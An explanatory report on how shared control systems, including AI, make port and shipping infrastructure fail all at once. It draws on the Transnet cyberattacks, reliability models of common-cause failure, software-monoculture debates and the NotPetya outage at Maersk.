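# Correlated failure in AI-run infrastructure: evidence from cyberattacks on shipping and ports

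## How infrastructure comes to depend on one control system

Transnet Port Terminals, a South African state company, coordinates its container terminals with a program called Navis. On 4 December 2026 it found malicious software in Navis and took the program offline as a precaution. Five terminals around the country stopped handling containers (Malinga, 2026, *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident*). On 8 December they were working at about 70% of capacity (Gibson, 2026, *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations*). The independently operated Durban Gateway Terminal kept working because it uses its own systems (eNCA, 2026, *Transnet Port Terminals declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident*).

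Navis is conventional software. Operators are now adding machine learning to such systems, and in some places it also steers the vehicles, so a similar dependence is forming around AI. *AI-run infrastructure* means physical or digital services in which a machine-learning system makes or carries out operating decisions. A *shared control system* is a single software system, model or service that several sites or operators need in order to run. When does sharing such a system turn a local fault into a shutdown at every site, and how much can separate systems, isolation and backup ways of working help?

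Much of the evidence comes from attacks on ports, which hit ordinary programs rather than AI models, so it should be applied to AI with care. When a program goes offline, the failure is obvious. An AI model can also stay online and send the same wrong instruction to every site it controls, and the port attacks provide little evidence about that kind of failure.

### Correlated, common-cause and cascading failure

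*Correlated failure*, the broadest of the terms, covers any failures that occur together more often than they would if independent, whatever the reason. In a *common-cause failure*, several units fail from a shared cause, such as a bad update. In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one unit causes the next to fail.

An earlier attack on Transnet, in July 2021, involved all three. It disrupted the company's container terminals in Durban, Cape Town, Gqeberha and Ngqura (ABC News, *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack*, 2026). Independent faults would almost never disable systems at four ports in the same week, so the failures were correlated. Their common cause was the company's IT, which all the terminals used. The disruption then cascaded to private terminals that the attackers had not touched, which became congested, and some ships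 went elsewhere, according to *Event: Cyberattack, 2021*, a case record by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

The distinction is worth keeping because a port can solve one problem and still have the other. The private terminals' own software protected them from the common cause, but not from the queue that formed when neighbouring terminals stopped.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes failures that spread from one institution to another from failures that hit many institutions at once. Its example of the first kind is the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off others. The second kind can occur when many services adopt the same AI model, so that one fault appears in all of them. This is a *monoculture*, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The paper also describes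 how different models can fail together because developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar designs. An operator who buys systems from two suppliers may therefore find that they are less independent than they appear.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that AI agents within a single organisation can fail together. AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent's mistake can pass to the next and grow on the way. Agents that rest on similar models can also all fail on the same input, even if they exchange no messages. Testing each agent alone would miss both problems, so the paper warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". However, it classifies possible failures and gives little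 evidence of how often they happen.

### What a terminal operating system does

The Transnet terminals depended on a *terminal operating system*, the software that tracks containers and directs cranes, yard vehicles and gates. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a platform that communicates with all the equipment in the terminal and directs movements using data from sensors and cameras.

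Before a ship arrives, planners use the control system to assign a berth and work out the order of unloading, which depends on where each container sits on board. Fraunhofer CML (2015), a German research centre for maritime logistics, lists berth planning, stowage planning and crane scheduling among the system's functions. Once a quay crane has lifted a container off, the system assigns it a vehicle and a slot in the yard. Radio tags and cameras confirm where it ends up.

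The container may then wait for days while the system exchanges information with customs and other logistics platforms. The port operator DP World's *Terminal Operating System* lists this function alongside yard tracking and gate management. Before a truck can leave with the right cargo, equipment at the gate must identify the truck, the system must match it to a container, and a yard crane must receive an instruction to fetch that container from its slot. In many terminals the same software also supplies data for invoicing, staff planning and train loading.

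Without all this, a working crane is of little use. The driver can still lift a container, but cannot reliably tell which of several thousand to lift, where to put it, or whether customs has released it. Containers are stacked, so the one a customer wants may be under others, and each unrecorded move makes the next search harder. Staff can do part of the job on paper, as Transnet's did in 2021, but much more slowly.

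The 2021 attack on Transnet shows how much its container operations depended on one system. The South African news site TechCentral reported that Transnet's ports stayed open, except for the container terminals, and that staff recorded ship movements by hand. The South African government's *Minister Pravin Gordhan commends Transnet for restoring full ports operations* called Navis "the main system responsible for the container operations".

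Automated terminals have even less to fall back on, because there may be no driver in the cab. Rotterdam has some of the most heavily automated terminals in the world. Malicious software hit one container terminal there in June 2017 and stopped cranes and container processing for days, according to CESNI (2023), the European committee that sets standards for inland navigation.

### Three roles for AI

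In such a system, AI can advise staff, who then decide; set the schedule that people and machines follow; or act without anyone's approval. The software may be nearly identical in all three roles, which differ in whether a person has to agree before something moves.

A digital twin, a running computer model of a terminal, is a typical advisory system when staff use it to test a new procedure before changing anything in the yard. GAO found digital twins at nine of ten large foreign ports and one of the ten largest US ports in June 2023. These figures are only a rough guide to how common AI advice is, because not every digital twin uses AI and some can feed automatic decisions.

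As of September 2026, the rail terminal operator Ferrovalle planned to install an AI optimisation platform from the software company INFORM in Mexico City, covering yard, equipment and train operations (Strong, 2026, *Ferrovalle selects INFORM for smart yard*). Software of this type schedules jobs and assigns them to machines.

At the port of Tianjin in northern China, driverless vehicles carry containers between ships and the yard around the clock, according to *Robots learn from old hands at Tianjin Port* (2026), an article on the state-run site China.org.cn. The vehicles plan their own routes, avoid obstacles and return to charge when their batteries run low, without a person approving each turn. The article is promotional in tone, and is better evidence that the vehicles operate than of how well they work.

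The harm from losing the AI depends on its role. Staff who use it as an adviser can carry on with their own judgement. A yard that uses it for scheduling can work through the current plan, but then somebody has to write the next one by hand. Driverless vehicles have nobody on board to take over, and even one that steers itself needs instructions about which container to fetch. Dependence can also grow without any change to the software, because people who have accepted a machine's advice for years may lose the ability to work without it. Reid and colleagues discuss this as skill atrophy.

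GAO's June 2023 count is the broadest available measure of how far AI control of ports has gone, though it is more than three years old.

| Technology in use at one terminal or more | Ten largest US container ports | Ten selected foreign ports |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine-learning systems | 5 | 10 |
| Automated gantry cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Automated guided vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 | 6 |

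These figures overstate how widely ports use the technology, because GAO counted a port if even one of its terminals used it and chose the foreign ports from the 21 busiest of 2019. Automated equipment also does not necessarily use AI. A crane can follow fixed rules without a learned model, and one Rotterdam terminal began automating in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning. According to GAO, terminals usually automate their gates first, then buy automated cranes and vehicles, and add AI last.

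An article in the Thai outlet PostToday (2026) on making Laem Chabang a smart port describes driverless trucks and AI at the port's Terminal D, part of an investment of more than 20 billion baht. But *AI commercial returns questioned…* (Bylett, 2026) reports a widening gap between adoption and commercial returns, citing research by Boston Consulting Group and an industry standards body, the Terminal Industry Committee 4.0.

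On this evidence, AI plans work and drives vehicles within individual terminals, and none of these deployments puts several ports under one AI model. Several ports do already share a terminal operating system, and GAO expects AI and machine learning to be added to this kind of software to improve scheduling and the use of equipment. If joint AI control of ports arrives, an upgrade to this shared software is a likely way for it to happen.

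### The layers that sites can share

"One control system" is a simplification. An AI service has several layers, and two operators can differ in one layer but depend on the same supplier for another.

| Shared layer | What the sites have in common | How one fault can reach them all |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Copies of one trained model | Every copy misjudges the same input |
| Model provider | One company behind the models, even if the models differ | An outage or a contract dispute removes all of them |
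| Cloud | The data centres in which the software runs | Services from unrelated vendors go down together |
| Identity service | The system that checks who may log in | Staff and machines cannot reach software that still works |
| Update channel | The route by which new software arrives | A faulty or malicious update lands everywhere |
| Data feed | Positions, weather, ship arrivals or customs status | Bad data misleads different models in the same way |
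| Remote staff | One control room for machines at many sites | A lost link, or too many calls for help, leaves machines waiting |

Ports have already had trouble with some of these. The law firm Clyde & Co's *From physical security to cyber resilience* (2026) describes how malicious software entered one company through a compromised update and spread across its global network. It disabled thousands of servers and paralysed terminals in several countries, causing losses above $300 million. UNCTAD records that after the 2021 attack on Transnet, the response team had to oversee the rebuilding of part of the identity layer, the company's Active Directory server. Active Directory is Microsoft's register of users and machines, and most logins in a typical company network pass through it.

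Even competitors share data feeds. Many ports have a port community system, a neutral platform through which shipping lines, terminals and hauliers exchange information. GAO found one at all ten of the foreign ports it studied and at eight of the ten American ones. Two rival terminals that run different software may still take their ship and cargo data from the same platform.

Automation often moves staff to remote locations rather than removing them, and these staff are easy to overlook. Some of the cranes GAO describes still need a person to guide the container through the last few inches, and that person may sit in another building. If one room serves many cranes, they all depend on that room's network link and staffing.

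An AI system depends on cloud services, logins, updates, data and remote staff in much the same way as a conventional one does, so lessons from the port attacks about these layers carry over with little change. But a flaw in what the AI model has learned can produce the same bad decision at every site even when every server, login and data feed works perfectly. Evidence on that kind of failure has to come from research on AI models.

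### Why operators consolidate

The reasons for sharing are mostly good ones, which is why the practice spreads.

Cost is the most obvious reason for sharing one control system. Automation requires a large upfront investment, and a few of the people GAO interviewed said that a terminal needs a minimum volume to recover it. One put that minimum at 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot containers a year, more than most US container ports handle. An operator can share software and the engineers who maintain it across several sites, which it cannot do with a crane, and some private companies run terminals in many countries. State owners have the same incentive. Transnet runs South Africa's busiest terminals, so a single purchasing decision can determine which system most of the country's container trade depends on. ABC News quotes Noëlle Van der Waag-Cowling, a cybersecurity researcher at Stellenbosch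 University, who warned that reliance on a few large state-owned operators leaves essential services vulnerable.

Maintenance is a good reason to rely on one system. A single up-to-date system with a competent team can be safer than five old ones that nobody has time to repair, which would mostly give an attacker five easy targets. According to UNCTAD, Transnet upgraded and patched all its older operating systems after the 2021 attack, and that work grows with every separate version a company keeps.

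AI gives operators another reason to share a control system, because they can pool their data. The Tianjin vehicles learned from decades of veteran drivers' experience, which one specialist spent years converting into data and algorithms. Few terminals could afford to repeat that work, but copying the finished model costs very little. Sharing also lets sites learn from each other's rare events, since a near miss in one yard can become training data for every yard. But the copies inherit the gaps in the drivers' experience along with their skill, so a situation that no driver in the data ever met is new to every copy at once.

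Some dependence also builds up without anyone choosing it. Reid and colleagues describe organisations in which each department automates its own work separately. The departments still need one another, so somebody connects their agents. For example, the agent that processes a new employee has to reach the ones that grant computer access and set up pay. Each link saves time, and nobody has to approve the connected agents as a shared control system.

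Enthusiasm for port automation exceeds the evidence of its benefits. GAO looked for studies and data on its results and found too little to draw broad conclusions. GAO's interviewees disagreed about performance, with some reporting denser container stacking and others slower handling. They also named the growing number of internet-connected systems as a source of cyber risk. Operators usually decide to consolidate based on a budget and a forecast. The savings appear in their accounts every year, but the cost of all sites stopping together doesn't appear until it happens.

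## When sharing one system raises the expected loss

Suppose ten container terminals each run their own control system, and each system has a 1% chance per year of an outage that stops its terminal. Assume for now that the outages are independent and equally long. The group averages 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 terminal outages a year, or one every ten years.

Suppose the operator now replaces the ten systems with one that is exactly as reliable as each of the old ones. It fails in 1% of years and shuts down all ten terminals when it does, so the average is still 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 terminal outages a year, and counting outages alone would show no change.

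But the outages now come all at once. With separate systems, at least one terminal stops in 9.6% of years, and it is nearly always just one. The chance that all ten stop in the same year is 0.01 to the power of ten, which is effectively zero. With the shared system, all ten stop in 1% of years and none stop in the rest. A manager who runs the shared system for thirty years has a 74% chance of never seeing it fail, and may well conclude that sharing was a great success.

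### The condition for sharing to pay

Whether sharing one system raises the expected loss depends on how much worse it is to lose ten terminals together than to lose one terminal on ten occasions. Let L(k) be the loss when k terminals stop at once, n the number of terminals, p the yearly probability that a separate system fails, and q the yearly probability that the shared system fails.

The expected loss with the shared system is q × L(n). With separate systems, one would have to add up the losses from one, two, three or more simultaneous outages, each weighted by its probability. When p is small, nearly all of the total comes from single outages, so it is roughly n × p × L(1). Sharing therefore lowers the expected loss when

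q × L(n) < n × p × L(1)

If ten stopped terminals cost ten times as much as one, sharing lowers the expected loss whenever q is below p. But if L(10) = 100 × L(1), q must be below p/10. In the example, each of the old systems failed once in a hundred years, so the shared system would have to fail less than once in a thousand. With q = 0.5%, each terminal would have half as many outages, but the expected loss would be five times as large.

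The approximation is accurate enough here. If losses grow with the square of the number of stopped terminals, which also gives L(10) = 100 × L(1), the exact expected loss with separate systems is 0.109 × L(1) instead of 0.1 × L(1). Even the 0.109 figure is slightly too high, because two outages in the same year will usually fall in different weeks. The approximation becomes inaccurate when n × p is no longer small, for instance with a hundred terminals or very unreliable software.

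A more serious difficulty is that no operator could confirm a q of 0.1% from experience. As a rule of thumb, an operator that has gone T years without a failure can be 95% confident only that the yearly failure probability is below about 3/T, so confirming 0.1% would take about 3,000 failure-free years. Ten separate systems would produce ten times as many system-years of experience each year as one shared system. Transnet's terminals lost shared systems in July 2021 and again in December 2026, far more often than once in a thousand years, but a company that makes the news for its outages is not typical. Evidence for a low q therefore has to come mostly from design and testing, and it deserves some suspicion.

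### Why ten closures can cost more than ten times one

When one terminal closes, its customers can often use another. Some ships diverted during the 2021 attack on Transnet, and Durban Gateway Terminal kept working in December 2026 because it had its own systems. If every terminal within reach runs on the failed system, ships have nowhere to divert to.

Consider an example with invented numbers. Each of the ten terminals normally handles 100 containers an hour and could handle 120. A diverted container costs one unit in extra trucking and delay. A container that no terminal can handle costs ten units, because a factory waits for parts or a load of fruit spoils.

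| Terminals stopped | Containers diverted per hour | Containers stranded per hour | Loss, as a multiple of L(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 140 | 160 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 41 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The factor of 100 arises because ten closures affect ten times as many containers as one, and each container costs ten times as much. More generally, if the neighbours can absorb one closed terminal, q must be lower than p by at least the factor by which a stranded container costs more than a diverted one. Even two neighbouring terminals that share a system need a q of about p/3 or lower, because the spare capacity has run out by the second closure.

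Recovery adds to the loss when all the terminals fail together. If all ten stop for a week, a week's cargo is waiting when they restart. With a fifth more capacity than normal traffic needs, they take five weeks to clear it. The same few specialists may also have to restore all ten sites.

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar claim about computers in general. They argued that risk in critical infrastructure grows faster than the number of machines, and that the loss from a wholesale failure depends on what still works afterwards. The second point is convincing, but the first relies on rules of thumb about how a network's value rises with its number of users, which they concede are probably not precise.

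Losses do not always grow this way. Ten terminals on different continents cannot take over each other's cargo, so ten closures may cost about ten times as much as one. Two terminals at either end of the same shipping route may even lose less if they fail together than if they fail at different times, since a closure at one end already stops the traffic between them. The effect depends on whether the sites that share a system also serve as each other's backup, as terminals in one country or region often do.

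### Systems that are only partly independent

The separate systems in the example never fail from a common cause, which is unrealistic. Reliability engineers have a simple way to correct for this, the *beta-factor model*. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, presents it as the most commonly used model of its kind. It splits a unit's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to causes that it shares with the other units:

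λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), with β = λ(common) / λ

Beta is thus the fraction of a unit's failures that have a common cause. When one unit fails, beta is the probability that the same cause takes down all the others.

For example, a system might have two redundant units, either of which can do the job alone, that each fail with probability Q = 1%. If a share β = 10% of that probability comes from a common cause that disables both units, they fail together from that cause with probability β × Q = 0.001. They can also fail separately at the same time, with probability (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081, so the total probability of losing both is about 0.00108. An engineer who assumes the units are independent would calculate 0.01² = 0.0001, which understates the risk by a factor of almost eleven.

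Adding more units hardly helps, because the common cause remains. A third unit would make a joint failure a hundred times less likely if all three were independent, but with β = 10% it only reduces the probability from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

The model weakens the case for separate systems at the ten terminals. If each terminal runs its own installation of similar software, with p = 1% and β = 10%, all ten stop together with probability 0.1%. The expected loss is then 0.001 × 100 + 10 × 0.009 × 1 = 0.19 times L(1), nearly double the figure for independent systems. A shared system would have a lower expected loss if q were below 0.19%, which is about p/5 instead of p/10. An operator who assumes that separate systems fail independently will therefore require a shared system to be more reliable than it needs to be.

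Rausand describes a checklist for estimating beta in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. Its roughly 40 questions cover matters such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The resulting beta is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the computers that decide when to trigger a safety function, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the action. These ranges are not suitable for AI. Rausand lists "same software" among the factors that make several units vulnerable to one cause, and copies of one AI model share all of their learned behaviour. For a flaw in the model, beta could be close to 100%. For different models, beta depends on how often they fail on the same inputs, which researchers can measure.

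The model also assumes that a common cause disables either all the units or none, so it can't represent a bad update that stops six terminals out of ten. Rausand points out that because the total failure rate stays fixed, lowering beta in the model raises the rate of independent failures. A real improvement, such as keeping the terminals' networks apart, should make common-cause failures rarer without making other failures more frequent. Analysts can compensate for this, but Rausand notes that they often forget to.

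Common-cause failures also need not happen at the same moment. In Rausand's example, humidity in a room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart. A flaw in a shared AI model could also cause failures at different times. If the trigger is an unusual type of container, one terminal will meet it first, and operators at the other nine can take its failure as a warning. They get no such warning if the trigger is a storm or a bad data feed that reaches every terminal in the same hour.

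Acting on the warning requires treating one failure as evidence about the rest. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, does this when it assesses the risk from a fault at a power plant. Its analysts raise both the failure probability of the affected component and the probability that the redundant components have the same deficiency. In its experience, the higher chance of common-cause failure is often a large part of what makes such a fault serious. At the ten terminals, with β = 10%, a failure at one would mean a one in ten chance that its cause takes down all of them.

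### The monoculture argument in computer security

*CyberInsecurity* is the classic statement of the case against monoculture. It focuses on Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argues that malicious programs such as Nimda and Slammer could spread so fast because nearly all the machines had the same weaknesses and the attacker did not have to guess. As in the beta-factor model, backup machines protect against random faults but are no help against an attack that can reach them all through a shared flaw.

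Operators of critical infrastructure, including ports, are reluctant to install patches because they cannot risk an update that breaks something, so known flaws stay unfixed. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch against it had been available for six months.

They proposed a rule that no operating system may exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry. In the ten-terminal example, this would mean two systems with five terminals each. If the two systems failed independently, the probability of a total stoppage would fall from q to q², or from 1% to 0.01%. Expected loss would fall much less, because the five surviving terminals would have room for only a fifth of the diverted cargo. With the invented costs from the table, it would be about 2 × q × 41 = 82 × q, in units of L(1), compared with 100 × q for a single system.

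Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later pointed out flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that growing different kinds of potato protects against blight because there are hundreds of kinds, whereas with operating systems "two is little better than one". He also argued that a single system locked down by experts can be far more secure than two set up by less skilled staff. In the sharing condition, this means q may be well below p.

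*CyberInsecurity* distinguishes ordinary computers, run by people with little training, from unique and indispensable targets such as airport flight control, which a society can identify and guard. A control system for ten terminals seems more like flight control than like a million home computers. Geer and colleagues were confident that advanced societies had largely made the investments needed to guard such targets. The two attacks on Transnet suggest that this confidence is not warranted for ports.

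Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and called the conventional view of monoculture an oversimplification that misleads. They recommended deploying a monoculture together with automated diversity, meaning software that randomly varies its own internal layout from one machine to the next. Their reasoning appears at more length in the record of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three kinds of attack:

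- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can get one standard configuration right.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since one error is present everywhere.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose the weakest machine as the way in.

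The workshop's experts believed that configuration attacks were the most common, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead. They admitted that they had no good data on this, and they expected attackers to move on to other kinds of attack once the easy vulnerabilities were fixed.

Automated diversity has a serious drawback for terminals. An attack that relies on knowing a program's internal layout will fail if the layout has changed, but the program will often crash. A crash is much better than a theft for an office computer with secret files, but at a terminal the crash is itself an outage. According to the workshop record, the method does not help where availability is crucial. Varying the memory layout also would not correct an AI model's learned mistakes, because every copy would still make the same decisions.

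Arguments for diversity usually pay too little attention to trust attacks. Suppose the ten terminals run ten different systems, but an attacker who breaks into one can get into all the others through the network. If each system has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the attacker gets into all ten in 9.6% of years.

| Arrangement of the ten terminals | Yearly chance that all ten stop | Expected yearly loss, as a multiple of L(1) |
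|---|---|---|
| Independent systems, p = 1% | practically zero | 0.1 |
| Similar systems, p = 1%, β = 10% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| One shared system, q = 1% | 1% | 1 |
| One shared system, q = 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Different systems, but one break-in reaches all | 9.6% | 9.6 |

All the figures assume L(10) = 100 × L(1). The last row is an extreme case, since a real attacker would not always get through to every terminal. Still, ten different systems on an open network can be worse than one shared system.

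### Arguments from hiring and lending

Much of the recent theory about monoculture concerns algorithms that judge people, and a good deal of it does not apply to infrastructure.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that both firms will rationally adopt, even though their hires would be better on average if neither did.

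The proof depends on what happens to the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluators instead, it often gets their first choice, and it benefits from their independent judgment. An algorithm only as accurate as the evaluators would therefore be the worse option for a firm whose rival already uses it. At some higher accuracy, such a firm is indifferent between the two. The algorithm then gives it no advantage, but each firm faces a more accurate rival, who is more likely to have taken the best candidate. Both would gain if they both went back to their own evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it, but both remain worse off than when both used their own evaluators.

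Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem depends on the fact that once one firm has hired a candidate, the other must choose from those who remain. Terminals that receive instructions from the same system do not use up each other's instructions, so the theorem does not show that sharing makes outages more costly. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat correlated failure after an unexpected shock as a separate concern. Their result might apply where users of port software compete for something scarce, for example if every shipping line's AI chose the same alternative port after a closure, but this is speculation.

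The conflict between private and collective interest carries over, but through a different mechanism. If each of the ten terminals belongs to a different company and the shared system fails in 0.5% of years, joining halves a company's own outages, so each company joins. Once all ten have joined, a failure leaves no terminal to take diverted cargo, and the expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5 times L(1). Much of that loss falls on shippers and their customers rather than on the terminals.

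In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against several objections but mention computer security only in a footnote. The most prominent objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will find no work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. They argue similarly about lending, since creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

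Outages have no such fixed total. In hiring, ten people lose out in every round. In the ten-terminal example, sharing leaves the average number of outages unchanged, but there are none in most years and ten in a bad one. Sharing is a problem only because of this variation. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their defence weakens without exclusivity. They mention film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would shut more people out. A fault that can stop any number of terminals at once is more like the film awards than the job market.

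The argument from market forces is also weaker for ports than for hiring. If all its rivals rely on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates that the algorithm overlooks, which limits how bad the market as a whole can get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also bounds the welfare loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk there. A terminal with its own system can likewise profit when its neighbours stop, but it has to pay for that system every year and may wait decades to profit from it. The hiring results concern the quality of the people hired, so they don't bound the damage from a rare stoppage of every port in a region.

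Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it explores too little. When everyone pools their experience and always picks what looks best, unlucky early results can lead them all to abandon the better option, which separate groups are more likely to discover. Ten terminals under one AI scheduler could similarly settle on a mediocre method of stacking containers. They would then run less efficiently every day, but this problem has little to do with outages.

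Two of their other points do apply here. Separate algorithms often make the same mistakes, so diversity helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Beta makes the same correction to the sharing condition. They also suggest combining many algorithms into a single *ensemble*, for example by averaging their judgements. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 runs, the ensemble chose better people than either a single ordinary algorithm or separate ones. A port operator could use an ensemble to make wrong instructions less likely, provided the models in it do not all err together. But the ensemble would still be one service, and all ten terminals would stop if it went offline.

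## NotPetya at Maersk: how the attack spread and how the company recovered

In the ten-terminal example, the worst arrangement by far was an open network on which one break-in reaches every site. The Danish shipping company A.P. Moller-Maersk had a similar network in 2017, when it handled about 18% of the world's container shipping. On 27 June, a malicious program called NotPetya, which had entered through one office in Ukraine, disabled Maersk's computers around the world in about an hour.

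The United States, Britain and three allied governments later attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, which had aimed it at Ukraine rather than Maersk. The malware reached at least 65 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which reconstructs the Maersk case from public sources.

Most public information about the case comes from Maersk executives. Adam Banks, the technology chief, led the recovery. Andrew Powell became head of information security a year later, and Jim Hagemann Snabe was chairman. The main outside investigator is Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who spent about nine months on NotPetya for the book *Sandworm* and described the findings to Jack Rhysider on the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. The executives and Greenberg agree on the course of events but often give different numbers.

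### From one server to the whole company

Many companies that pay tax in Ukraine use M.E.Doc, a program sold by a small family firm in Kyiv. Attackers took over the program's update server and hid NotPetya in an update of 22 June. The malware lay dormant until 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday, and then began to spread by itself.

Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Odessa office, and Greenberg knew of no other Maersk computer that had it. The server was due to move to the cloud. The day before the attack, a domain administrator, whose account had control over machines throughout the company, logged on to it, took an inventory and logged off. Banks explains in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials from the server and could then enter other Maersk machines as the administrator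 would. Within seven minutes it had infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers and, according to Banks, had essentially run out of machines to infect.

No one could have responded fast enough to stop NotPetya from spreading. *Cyberattack* (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019), a business-school case compiled from published sources, reports that administrators at Maersk's IT headquarters in London took nearly half an hour to realise what was happening. Testing the update on a single machine first would not have helped either, because NotPetya could spread through the network from one infected machine.

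NotPetya could also spread through a flaw in Windows, for which Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017. Banks said that Maersk had installed the patch, but that it blocked only one of the malware's routes. Wesley and colleagues are more critical, describing PCs and servers that ran versions of Windows Microsoft no longer patched. The company's senior system administrators had warned in 2016 that this could lead to a crippling attack, and the leadership approved an upgrade. But the administrators' bonuses depended on keeping the existing systems running, and they never carried it out. An upgrade causes small, visible interruptions, so the bonus scheme gave staff a reason to avoid one, even though this left the company with a larger risk that nobody was measuring.

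The identity service was the layer that turned one infected office into a worldwide stoppage. The M.E.Doc update reached only one Maersk machine, and a terminal in New Jersey did not need Ukrainian tax software. But the same administrator accounts worked in both New Jersey and Odessa, and the network let someone in one place log in to the other. Better patching might have slowed NotPetya, but a stolen administrator's login works on patched machines too. The speed of the spread suggests that Maersk's network was *flat*, meaning that it had few internal barriers.

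At Banks's previous employer, in the payments industry, no one had permanent administrator rights, and staff had to request them for a limited period. He guessed that with the same rule, Maersk would have lost 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000. This is a rough guess from an executive explaining a policy he had since adopted, so the exact ratio means little. But even if his estimate was ten times too low, Maersk would have lost less than a tenth as many machines as it did.

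### One hundred and fifty copies of the same register

The worst loss was the company's *domain controllers*, the servers that run the identity service in a Windows network. They check each login, and each request from one program to another, against the Active Directory register. Without them, even a rebuilt server cannot verify who is allowed to use it.

Maersk had about 150 of these servers, all holding the same register, according to Wesley and colleagues. A fire or a broken disk in one office would have done little harm, because a replacement could copy the register from any of the others. NotPetya wiped almost all of them at once. In terms of the beta-factor model, the copies gave Maersk strong protection against independent failures but almost none against a common cause. Three copies, with one kept offline, would have been safer.

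Accounts differ on how much else survived. Rhysider says NotPetya destroyed all the backups. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks recalls that the mainframes, Linux machines and data storage network escaped infection, so Maersk could restore data from backups, but that the index to those backups was on an infected server. Wesley and colleagues also report that Maersk backed up its data every few days and kept the copies offline. If these last two accounts are right, the company still had much of its data but had lost the means to find it and control access to it.

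### Terminals, ships and bookings

About 3,000 trucks a day came to Maersk's terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey. Drivers stopped at a checkpoint, where a voice over an internet phone line told them where to go and what to pick up. On 27 June the line went dead. More than 800 trucks queued for over a mile, and some drivers waited six hours before the police told them to leave. Maersk's email was also down, so the company could not explain the closure. One driver eventually got a message from a Gmail account, but it gave no reopening date.

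The attack disrupted 17 terminals, including those in Los Angeles, Algeciras and Mumbai and the automated terminal in Rotterdam that stopped for days that June. Idaho National Laboratory describes problems with cranes and gates at the 17, while Greenberg describes a complete shutdown. Maersk's terminals division had listed 73 terminals the year before, so the attack affected fewer than a quarter of them, even though it hit nearly all of the company's office computers.

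Ships did much better. Most had no live connection to the company network during the attack, and crews must have procedures for running a ship on their own. Wesley and colleagues judge that the attack had minimal effect on ships that were already loaded. Idaho National Laboratory, however, reports that the malware reached computers on vessels that communicate with ports. Both accounts are consistent with ships being able to sail but having trouble on arrival, because nobody ashore could look up what was on board.

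Online ordering, which customers normally used for 90% of their orders, also stopped. Staff took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp, stuck paper notes on packages and tracked them in spreadsheets. Others checked the contents of containers by hand. Powell said Maersk gave priority to temperature-controlled cargo, and time-sensitive medicines were a particular worry, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

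Snabe told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that, with this improvised system, Maersk lost only about 20% of its volume during the outage. Supply Chain Dive reports that volumes at Maersk Line, the container shipping business, fell 2.5% after customers diverted bookings during the first two weeks. The two figures are compatible if the smaller one covers a whole quarter, because losing 20% for ten days to two weeks reduces a quarter's volume by 2% to 3%.

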